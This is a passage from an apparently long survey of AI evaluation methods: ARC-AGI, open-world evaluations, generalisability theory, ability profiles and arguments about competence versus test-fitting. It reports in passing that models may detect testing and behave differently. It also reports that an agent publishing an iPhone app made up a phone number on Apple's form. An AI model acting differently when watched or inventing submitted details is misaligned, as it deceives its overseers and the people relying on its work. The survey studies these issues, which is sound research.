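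Generating the items automatically would take less work, but a fixed generator has the weakness that led Chollet to avoid one. Chollet suggests a "teacher" program that keeps learning and sets each "student" system tasks that are new and difficult for it but still solvable. The teacher would need an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, or its tasks would eventually become repetitive. Chollet also suggests that an independent tester design secret variants of a game that a system has already learned. In each variant, the simplest optimal strategy from the original game would no longer be optimal. For example, a system trained on 16 characters in the video game Dota 2 might have to play with new ones, and its score would depend on how much practice it needed to reach a set standard.

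A test is less predictable if its private items differ in kind from the public ones than if they are more of the same. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, and its public games serve mainly to demonstrate the format. This gives developers less to imitate, but if a system scores lower on the private set, the drop could reflect the novelty of the games, a difference in difficulty, or both. Separating these effects would require people's scores on both sets.

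ARC Prize now routinely retires its tests. Its official contest will use ARC-AGI-2 for the last time in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Chollet and colleagues treat this constant replacement as a method in its own right, in which the organisers keep looking for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. When they can no longer find any, they will conclude that AI has reached general intelligence.

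This is a reasonable stopping rule, but it affects how to read the first scores on each new test. The organisers choose a format because current models do badly on it, so a launch score below 1% shows that they found a weakness, not that models are generally at 1% of the human level. How long each test lasts may be more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. On ARC-AGI-2, a model scored above 90% about 16 months after launch. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. Models may be getting better at adapting to new tests, or developers may be getting faster at preparing for them, and the scores alone are consistent with both.

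Even when nobody can predict a test, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The conflict with comparability

All four methods make scores harder to compare. If one system takes last year's test and another takes this year's, the difference between their scores may come from the tests. A fair comparison needs a constant test, but developers optimise their systems for any test that stays constant. Thórisson and colleagues identified this conflict in 2016, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*.

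The Tiny Recursive Model's scores show the size of the problem. Chollet and colleagues report that this small network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2, although the two tests have the same format and come from the same organisation. Someone who saw the two scores without the system's name might conclude that they came from two systems, one much better than the other.

There are three partial solutions. Testers can run older systems alongside current ones on the new test, as long as the companies still offer them. They can also reuse some secret items from one edition in the next, as exam boards sometimes do, to put both editions on the same scale, but the reused items are the most likely to leak. Finally, they can test similar groups of people on every edition and report each system's score relative to theirs. This works only if the groups are similar and a typical person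 finds neither edition trivially easy or nearly impossible.

The conflict is less serious if we use separate scores to judge adaptation and to compare systems on a familiar kind of task. The best evidence about adaptation is a system's first score on a new kind of test, before its developers have had time to prepare. Later scores can still show which systems are better at that kind of task, since all the developers have had a chance to prepare by then. Benchmark reports would be easier to interpret if they stated how long the format had been public when the developers finished training each system.

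### Leaving the benchmark behind

Chollet's "teacher" was supposed to draw on the real world for its tasks. A more drastic step is to give a system a real job and observe what happens. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for tests of this kind. They define an open-world evaluation by five features, though a test need not have all of them:

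- It takes place among live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Researchers judge the result mainly by reading the record of what the agent did, and don't rely on a single score.

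For example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and money. In another project, an Anthropic researcher had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They may be too high because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. They may be too low because an agent that could do the job may fail over something incidental, such as a check designed to keep out bots. People running a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can't help the agent past each such obstacle or spend $1,000 on every attempt.

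### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the submission process than in the programming. The agent had to sign the app with the right certificates, prepare screenshots, write a privacy policy and put it on the web, fill in Apple's forms and respond to the reviewers if necessary. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that can operate a web browser and keep working for days. The team gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and told it that this was an evaluation.

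The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of those times were unavoidable, either because Apple requires a human for certain steps or because the harness crashed. The fifth time, the agent asked for help because it could not find the Apple account login details it had been given earlier. It then found another stored key and carried on.

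The run cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, without prompting, it began delegating the checks to smaller helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. This is a small example of adjusting to circumstances nobody had described in advance.

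The records also show that the agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, although it had been willing to ask for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have contributed, since they had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it. A test that recorded only whether Apple approved the app would not have revealed this.

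### Weaknesses of open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues list seven weaknesses of the method:

- Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and two groups with similar tasks may get results that can't be compared.
- A few runs can't rank systems, because the same agent may do better or worse from one run to the next by more than the difference between agents.
- A success under favourable conditions doesn't show how reliable the agent is.
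- Judging the work takes experts and a lot of their time.
- The records can be so long that researchers miss important behaviour.
- Human help makes it hard to say how much the agent achieved by itself.
- The internet changes, so the same task may be easier a year later, and an agent may simply find a ready-made solution online.

The problem of reliability is easy to put in numbers. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

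P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues published a single full run, after two rehearsals that stopped before submission, so they did not pick the best of 20. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a wide range of success rates, including rates as low as 20%.

Real work has another weakness as a test of adaptation, which the list doesn't cover: it may be untidy but still familiar. Developers have been submitting apps to Apple for many years, and Opus 4.6 had probably been trained on many guides to the process. The same model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. The comparison is rough, because the ARC-AGI-3 harness limited the model's performance, but one would expect these two results from a system that handles well-documented work much better than new situations.

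Open-world evaluations are therefore no substitute for tests that introduce deliberate changes. The app project could include such a test, for example by using a newly opened store whose rules were published after the model's training ended, or one that changes its requirements during the review. Apple raised no substantial objections to the app, so the project didn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection, which might have been the most informative part.

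### Passing tests and satisfying people

Some researchers keep an existing benchmark but replace its automatic check with the judgement of the people who would use the work, as METR did with SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers accepted the agents' work at a rate about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests did, so the agents were better at passing the tests than at producing, in a single attempt, work that maintainers would accept.

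The gap was even larger in the medical advice experiment, where the models did far better alone than when ordinary users consulted them. The result with users is more relevant to anyone who plans to offer such a model to the public.

Acceptance by real people or organisations is also a limited measure. Apple approved the breathing app even though its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has visible formatting errors. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that approval by a platform is only a rough sign of quality. METR's maintainers, by contrast, were strict even with human code. An approval rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the work, and it needs a human baseline as much as any other score.

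The app project had no such baseline. A useful one would have been competent programmers who had never published an iPhone app, working with the same accounts and the same rule about asking for help. Some of them would probably also have lost the login details, and they might have needed several days for what took the agent 45 minutes. We would then know which of the agent's difficulties were specific to it.

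## From a pattern of scores to a verdict

Changing the task, the environment and the company produces many separate scores, which evaluators have to combine into a conclusion about the system. The simplest way is to average them, but an average depends on which items the testers happened to include. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that must find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. Suppose the testers add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it succeeds in all of them. Its success rate rises from 50% to about 95%, although it is no better at finding its way.

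Systems with the same average score can also behave very differently. Burnell and colleagues examined how 68 agents from the Animal-AI competition did on 99 of its simplest tasks, in which the agent only had to reach a reward in an open arena. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its success fell predictably as the reward got smaller or farther away. Sparklemotion's results showed no clear pattern except that it did better when the reward was on its left than on its right. The side shouldn't matter to an agent that can navigate, so this looks like a solution fitted to something in its training. With only 99 tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the average would have hidden even a very large difference.

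### Modelling success from demands and abilities

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) contrasts reporting how well a system did on a test with estimating the ability that produced the result. For a set of mazes, a performance report gives the percentage solved. An ability-oriented report might give the largest maze that the system can reliably solve, which stays the same if the testers add a hundred tiny mazes. The drawback is that evaluators need to know what makes one maze harder than another, and they can't observe the ability directly.

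The usual model compares what an item demands with what the system can do:

p = σ(k(a − d))

- p is the probability that the system succeeds on the item.
- a is the system's ability, and d is the item's demand on that ability.
- k is how sharply success falls as the demand rises.
- σ is the same function as in METR's equation for time horizons, with 0 becoming 50%.

A system's ability is therefore the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's equation, the only demand is how long a task takes people.

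Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 demands in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long the item would take a competent person, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, on websites or in other tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on each demand, from 0 to "5 or more", following written descriptions of the levels. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people.

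The team then ran 15 language models on the items and estimated each model's ability on each scale. To keep other demands from interfering, they used only items on which no other demand was rated higher than the one they were measuring. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got 62% of the natural science items right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the testers repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%. Its estimated ability would still be 4.3, because the estimate depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of items there.

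Such a profile can explain a failure. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it lacks enough of the second ability, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for that.

The profile is more useful for this question if it also predicts success on unfamiliar tests. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get it right. They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The average over the models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the program's training, and 0.75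 for whole benchmarks left out. (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks; on unfamiliar tasks it was 0.85.)

These results suggest that the models' successes depend partly on abilities that many tests require. If every success were specific to one benchmark, ratings of general demands wouldn't help predict results on another. But the predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks, mainly for the models trained to reason at length, for which AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because their benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and had too few very hard items. Another explanation could be that developers had prepared those models for particular kinds of test, so that success on an item depended on its benchmark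 as well as its demands. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The same research group, the ADeLe Team, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with those that their items test over a wide enough range of difficulty. The match was 40% at best and zero for nine of the benchmarks. One of the nine, a set of civil service exam questions, is meant to measure logical reasoning but also requires several other abilities. The criterion is strict, but the result suggests that averaging a few "reasoning" benchmarks is a poor way to measure reasoning.

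Human baselines can be put on the same scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes defining each level by the estimated share of the world's population who would succeed at it, with each step up dividing that share by the same factor. The meaning of "level 4" would then not depend on which people took a particular benchmark, though the estimates rely on a language model to adjust results from particular groups to the whole world.

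An ability profile still doesn't show why a model succeeds on demanding items. If its developers had prepared it for every public benchmark in the collection, all its abilities would look higher than they are. The atypicality scale offers some protection against this, but GPT-4o had to guess how common each item was without seeing any model's training data. The method also covers only text so far, and the 15 models are several generations old.

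### How far a result generalises

Evaluators also need to know whether they would reach the same conclusion with other tasks, environments and partners. Psychologists can investigate this kind of question with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for tests of people. For example, an examiner who marks essays by 30 pupils may want to know how much of the difference between the pupils' marks would remain with another topic or marker. The theory splits the variation in scores into parts that come from the pupils, the topics, the markers and the combinations of these.

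For AI systems tested in several tasks, environments and social settings, a simple version is:

G = V / (V + T/n₁ + E/n₂ + S/n₃ + R/(n₁n₂n₃))

- G is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between systems. It runs from 0 to 1.
- V is the true variation between systems, over all the situations that the evaluators care about.
- T, E and S are the variation in how systems respond to particular tasks, environments and partners.
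- R is the remaining variation, including chance.
- n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of tasks, environments and partners in the test.

A task that is equally hard for every system doesn't add to T, because it leaves their order unchanged. T is large if different systems do relatively well on different tasks, as we would expect if developers had fitted each system to different tasks.

The table uses the invented values V = 20, T = 30, E = 10, S = 40 and R = 60, and a budget that covers 100 runs per system. It shows several ways to spend that budget, and what would happen with an unlimited number of tasks.

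| Tasks | Environments | Partners | Runs | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.29 |

In the first row, the denominator is 20 + 0.3 + 10 + 40 + 0.6, or 70.9. The hundred tasks almost eliminate the error from tasks, but all the error from using a single environment and a single partner remains, so even an unlimited number of tasks would barely help. In the second row, the denominator is 20 + 7.5 + 2 + 8 + 0.6, or 38.1, so the same number of runs gives a result nearly twice as dependable. The third row does slightly better because it samples partners most heavily, and these systems differ most in how they respond to partners.

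The calculation assumes that every system meets every combination of task, environment and partner, and that the tasks, environments and partners are random samples from the range the conclusion is supposed to cover. Five environments from one level generator support a conclusion only about that generator's levels. The formula also leaves out some combined effects, such as a system that might do badly only with certain partners in certain environments. A test with one environment and one partner can't average these effects out, so the true value in the first row could be lower than 0.28.

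G also depends on which systems are compared. If they were all close competitors and V were 5 instead of 20, the design with four tasks, five environments and five partners would give a G of only 0.22. A high G means that the ranking of the systems would hold up, but it doesn't show that any of them is competent. If one developer had prepared its system thoroughly for the whole range of situations, that advantage would count as part of V.

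### Generalisability in language models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. It reports separate coefficients for complete systems, meaning a model in a particular harness, and for the underlying models across harnesses. For complete systems the coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, so a new set of similar tasks would hardly change the rankings. For models they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. On some benchmarks, therefore, evaluators can tell which combination of model and harness is best but can say little about which model is best.

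Adding tasks would not solve this. With the harnesses already in the data, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks would help much more. Hardy and colleagues project a coefficient of about 0.44 when models are ranked on one benchmark, and 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over nine. The exact figures are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, but the pattern matches the invented example.

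Their analysis covers tasks, harnesses and benchmarks but has no term for partners. A small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how easy it is to leave partners out of such work. It ran three models through four harnesses on 15 customer service tasks, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. With so few tasks, the changes in ranking could be chance. The same language model played the customer throughout, so the experiment does not show how the models would have ranked with other customers. Results from Melting Pot and the experiment on medical advice suggest that partners can matter a great deal.

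*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three harnesses. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a harness that split each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Changes this large can reverse a ranking, but these two nearly cancel in an average. The harness can therefore matter for individual models even though it accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

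Gringras's coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anything from worthless to very good for ranking models. Estimating G well requires many systems, harnesses and benchmarks, and studies of expensive models rarely have enough.

### Skill relative to experience

Generalisability theory leaves out how a system came to be good at something. Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills takes this into account. Leaving out some weights, the contribution of one task is:

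I = θ × D / (P + E)

- θ is the level of skill that the system reaches.
- D is the generalisation difficulty, or how far a good solution goes beyond what the training examples already determine.
- P is the relevant prior knowledge that the system had from the start.
- E is the relevant experience it gained while learning.

The full measure averages this ratio over a stated range of tasks. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, so an ordinary benchmark would treat them as equal. The first had prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The second had prior knowledge of 0.4 and experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

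Task-specific optimisation scores badly on this measure. If developers build in the solution, P is high. If they train the system on a million similar puzzles, E is high and D is low, because the test puzzles hardly go beyond the training puzzles. The measure therefore expresses the difference between the two explanations of a high score better than any percentage of correct answers.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure for a real system. Chollet defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and by how much shorter that program could be if it could build on what the system already has. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find this length. Researchers can approximate it for small artificial tasks, but for a language model they would also need to know what was in the training data, which developers seldom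 publish, and how much of that data was relevant to the task.

It is also unclear where learning begins. If we start with the untrained network, the model's experience includes much of the internet, but if we start with the finished model, all of that counts as prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem by counting only actions taken during the test, but this ignores earlier practice.

### Evidence for a common ability

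A simpler reason to think scores reflect something general is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. The research group Epoch AI uses this tendency to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the ADeLe Team, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together from the pattern of results.

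Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concludes that a public leaderboard appears to rank language models on a single characteristic, similar to general intelligence. The ADeLe Team mentions a 2023 study by David Ilić that also found one general factor. But another 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and an analysis for Epoch in 2025 found two.

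Benchmarks may disagree about which models are better partly because some models are better prepared for particular tests. The original study of training on the test task found that newer models' lead almost disappeared once all the models had been trained for the task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training examples and then ranked the models by their test scores.

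Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks' rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models on average. With it, the average tau was 0.76, and they agreed on about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The increase was especially large for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

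The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores a single quantity could explain. That share rose from 70% to 86% after the training, and from 74% to 93% for Alibaba's Qwen models alone. This is good evidence that unequal preparation had made the models' strengths look more varied than they were.

The choice of models and benchmarks probably increased the agreement, though. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any two sensible tests will rank a model above one a hundredth of its size. The team also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had produced anomalies, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. All the models date from before 2025, so the agreement may differ among current leading models, which are more alike in size and have had much more specialised training.

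Equal training also measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, meaning how good it becomes after training for the task, rather than its ability to adapt. Their models could train on up to 50,000 examples of each task, so in Chollet's terms part of the models' experience was equal but not small. A system with context-sensitive competence should adjust to a change with few or no such examples.

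Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used much less help. They gave each model one example with its answer, then trained it on the test questions without showing it the answers, rewarding it for giving its own most frequent answer. Before this training, versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning scored about 27 points higher on average than the original, but afterwards the gap almost vanished.

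The 27 points may be too high, because most of the earlier scores came from different teams' papers and the testing conditions may have varied. When Wang and Heckel let models practise on only half of the test questions, the models did about as well on the other half, so having seen the questions probably doesn't explain the scores. A single answer can't have taught the original model much mathematics. Most of the fine-tuned versions' lead therefore seems to have come from familiarity with this kind of test, or at least from a skill the original model could develop with almost no instruction.

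The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had been trained on worked solutions from a much stronger model, kept their lead after all the models had had the same preparation. Equal preparation can therefore help to separate familiarity from ability as explanations for a high score. If a lead disappears, it was probably due to familiarity, so a lead that survives is better evidence of a difference in ability.

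### Whether the common factor is an ability

The correlations between benchmarks don't show what the common quantity is. This quantity could come from shared training targets. AI companies collect much the same text from the web, use similar practice material and track the same benchmarks. A company with a larger budget can do more of this, so its models could improve on every benchmark even if each improvement were specific to one kind of test.

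Zhang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this objection. If the correlations arose because some developers prepared more than others for the same benchmarks, giving every model the same preparation should have weakened them, but it strengthened them. The team also measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv that people wrote in 2025, after all the models were released. For models without instruction tuning, this measure predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning quite well, with an average tau of 0.78. No developer could have trained these models on those texts, so the common factor is more than practice for particular tests.

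A broader form of the objection remains, which is that the common factor could be a broad ability to handle the sort of material found on the web. All these models were first trained to predict text, and the new articles were similar in kind to older ones. Fine-tuning also didn't remove the differences in pretraining. The common factor rises with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and a model with more of it has usually been trained on more text of every kind, including text that resembles the benchmarks. Such an ability would be much wider than task-specific optimisation, but it wouldn't guarantee success in an unfamiliar environment or with unfamiliar partners.

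The ADeLe Team raises a different problem. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. If no current model could adapt to unfamiliar partners, scores on a test of this ability would be uniformly low, and the analysis would find no factor for it. Adding one model that could adapt might change the result. Psychologists can rely on their factors for decades because people's abilities have a fairly stable structure, but the range of available models changes every few months.

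The team also argues that models cannot both have only one to three underlying abilities and be "jagged", or strong in some places and surprisingly weak in others. This goes too far, because a factor that accounts for 70% of the variation leaves 30% for everything else, which is enough for some surprising weaknesses.

A more direct check would be to estimate the common factor from public benchmarks and measure how well it predicts models' first scores on a new kind of test, before any developer has prepared for that test. The new test would need several environments and partners, as generalisability theory implies, and every model would need a harness that preserves its memory. If the factor predicted those scores as well as it predicts scores on familiar benchmarks, common training targets would be a much less plausible explanation for the factor.

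## Whether the distinction can be drawn at all

A better test could not show whether the common factor is an ability unless having an ability differs from being well fitted to tests of it. There are four arguments that the two do not differ, or that no test could detect the difference.

### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose that a team of programmers has written out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Block argues as follows:

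- The machine would reply sensibly to anything a judge might type, including all the things the judge never gets round to typing.
- The machine has no intelligence of its own. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.
- Therefore no behaviour, actual or possible, is enough to make a system intelligent. It also matters how the system produces the behaviour.

The same argument applies to competence. A large enough table could hold the right action for every task, environment and partner, because senses with limited resolution can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. No tester could give such a machine an input that its makers had not foreseen.

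The obvious reply is that the table couldn't exist. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) uses the simpler case of adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A book of all the answers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so anyone who reliably gets such sums right must be using a method. Block gives a rough figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for hour-long conversations, but answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair answer to philosophers who define intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour. Evaluators have the more modest aim of finding the best explanation of a score, and a machine that can't exist doesn't explain any real system's score.

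Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, works out how soon a table would run out of space in a Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Each extra bit of information doubles the number of possible conversations, so a machine that can store M bits can cover conversations of at most about log₂ M bits. Shieber generously assumes that the whole universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, which gives a limit of about 670 bits. At roughly one bit per character of English, this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also allows for the time that communication takes. A short summary of that paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), gives a limit of a few seconds.

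McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the lookup table would be as stupid as Block assumes. If programmers had computed it automatically from a working model of a human mind, it might just be an optimised version of that model.

### What unpredictability adds

A lookup table would have to be impossibly large only if the tester might ask anything. A system could pass an ordinary benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions by storing 1,000 answers.

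Shieber compares an unpredictable test to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts hit the patch, it probably covers more than half the board. A random sample of questions likewise supports a conclusion about questions that nobody asked:

P < e^(−k(s − t)² / (2(1 − t)))

- P is the probability that a system without the ability does this well by luck.
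- k is the number of questions, drawn at random.
- s is the share of them that the system gets right.
- t is the share of all possible questions that a system must be able to get right to count as having the ability.

If t is 50% and s is 75%, P is below 1 in 500 for 100 questions and below 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

The questions also have to be secret. Shieber points out that the record of a successful test is strong evidence only for the person who chose the questions, because nobody else can tell whether the tester and the developer agreed on them beforehand. Testers also can't draw at random from every possible change to a task. They use the changes they think of, so the calculation supports a conclusion only about the range they sampled.

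Similar arithmetic applies to real models, which have far less storage than the universe. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order the alphabet, while a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds only about 10¹² bits. If such a model reliably solves letter puzzles in randomly shuffled alphabets, it can't be recalling a stored answer for each ordering and must be working from the order given in the question.

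Such a model might still fail at every other kind of analogy. The realistic alternative to competence is a few compact rules that cover a whole family of tests, such as the habit of running to the right that agents learned in the game CoinRun. Block mentions a similar machine, with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for the rest. The tricks could be like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which reacted to key words such as "father" and needed only about 200 lines of code. A limit on storage doesn't exclude rules and tricks, because they need so little of it, so testers have to find a change that makes the rules and tricks fail.

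### Every collection of tests is one more task

Block's argument leaves the idea of a general ability intact. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle attack the idea itself:

- A set of tests, with a rule for combining the scores, gives systems a single task, which is to get the highest combined score.
- More tests make it a different task but not a "general task", because there is no such thing.
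- A high score is therefore always evidence of skill at one particular task in one particular context.

They also argue that the skill doesn't belong to the agent alone. In one of their examples, a man with Alzheimer's disease wants to get to a museum in Manhattan. With a notebook of directions, he finds it easily. Without the notebook, he still gets there eventually, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. In the woods, with neither notebook nor phone, he can't find his way at all. On this view, the skill belongs to the man together with his notebook or the street grid. A harness is much like the notebook, which is why GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on its harness.

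Barack and Jaegle treat the oxygen the man needs to navigate as a background condition rather than part of the system, because he would also need it for tennis or mathematics. By the same rule, memory software that serves every task would be a background condition, whereas a harness written for one benchmark would be part of the system that produced the score.

We can describe any set of tests as one task, but some of these tasks have shortcuts that others lack. For example, CoinRun with the coin always at the far end and CoinRun with the coin anywhere are different tasks, and an agent that just runs to the right can reliably solve only the first. To tell whether an agent is competent or only fitted to the first task, we need to know how it performs when it moves to the second. Neither task has to be "general" for this comparison.

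This does make every claim of competence relative to a stated range of situations. Barack and Jaegle leave room for such ranges. They compare a context to the equation of a line, y = mx + b, in which changing x gives another point on the same line but changing m gives a different line. Similarly, some changes leave an agent in the same context and others put it in a new one. Barack and Jaegle don't specify which changes are which, so evaluators have to decide. A claim about a coding agent might cover any Python project, whoever maintains it, but no projects in other languages.

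A stated range is enough for most practical purposes, since people who use a coding agent want to know how it will do on projects like theirs. It isn't enough to show that a system is intelligent without qualification. Suppose one system scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, while a second system scores 0.5 on both. Which is better depends on how we weight the tests, and we can't work out the right weights from the systems themselves. Evaluators should state the range before they see any results, because otherwise they could narrow it until a fitted system passed or widen it until every system failed.

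### Training that covers everything

A stated range helps only if some of it is new to the system, and developers may be able to prevent that:

- Only a situation that training didn't cover can separate competence from fitting.
- Developers can keep widening the training until testers can't think of such a situation.
- At that point nothing separates the two, so sufficiently broad optimisation simply is competence.

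The conclusion is partly right, because an ability is real even if optimisation produced it. But a large set of training tasks can still cover a narrow range, as in CoinRun, where thousands of similar levels all had the coin at the right-hand end. If the coin's position had varied, running to the right would often have failed during training, and training would have rewarded looking for the coin.

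Similarly, the cooking agent that ignored its partner's taste for tomato soup had trained with partners who varied in habits and skill but not in what they wanted. Broad optimisation seems to make a system competent at handling whatever varied in training, so testers should vary something that stayed constant. If a system has practised on generated puzzles similar to the test's, that could be the puzzle format.

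Training can also vary the rules so much from task to task that no fixed solution works. Optimisation will then favour good ways of discovering rules. GPT-6 Astra may have had practice of this kind before it took ARC-AGI-3. If so, the practice probably gave it a real ability to learn such games, though how far that ability extends is an open question.

Developers probably can't anticipate everything. They may come close for a puzzle with a fixed format, but not for unsolved mathematical problems, or for software and laws that don't exist yet. Block considers a related objection, that a machine with conversations stored last year couldn't discuss this year's news. He replies that an intelligent person may not know the news either, like a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years. But Crusoe could make sense of the news once somebody told him, and a test of adaptation measures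 this ability.

Even when broad training works, it uses a lot of experience, which counts against it on Chollet's measure. The need for so much experience matters a great deal to people whose work keeps changing, and hardly at all to others.

### Whether people meet the same standard

The fourth argument turns the comparison round:

- Evolution, schooling and practice have fitted human abilities to a range of conditions too.
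- People do badly outside that range.
- If this kind of narrowness shows that a machine lacks competence, then people lack it as well.

Barack and Jaegle imagine Fred, a master axe-maker in the Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with far less effort. Fred would do badly on a modern aptitude test, and George would do badly on a test of the skills Fred needed. They argue that it makes no sense to ask which of them is more intelligent without naming a context.

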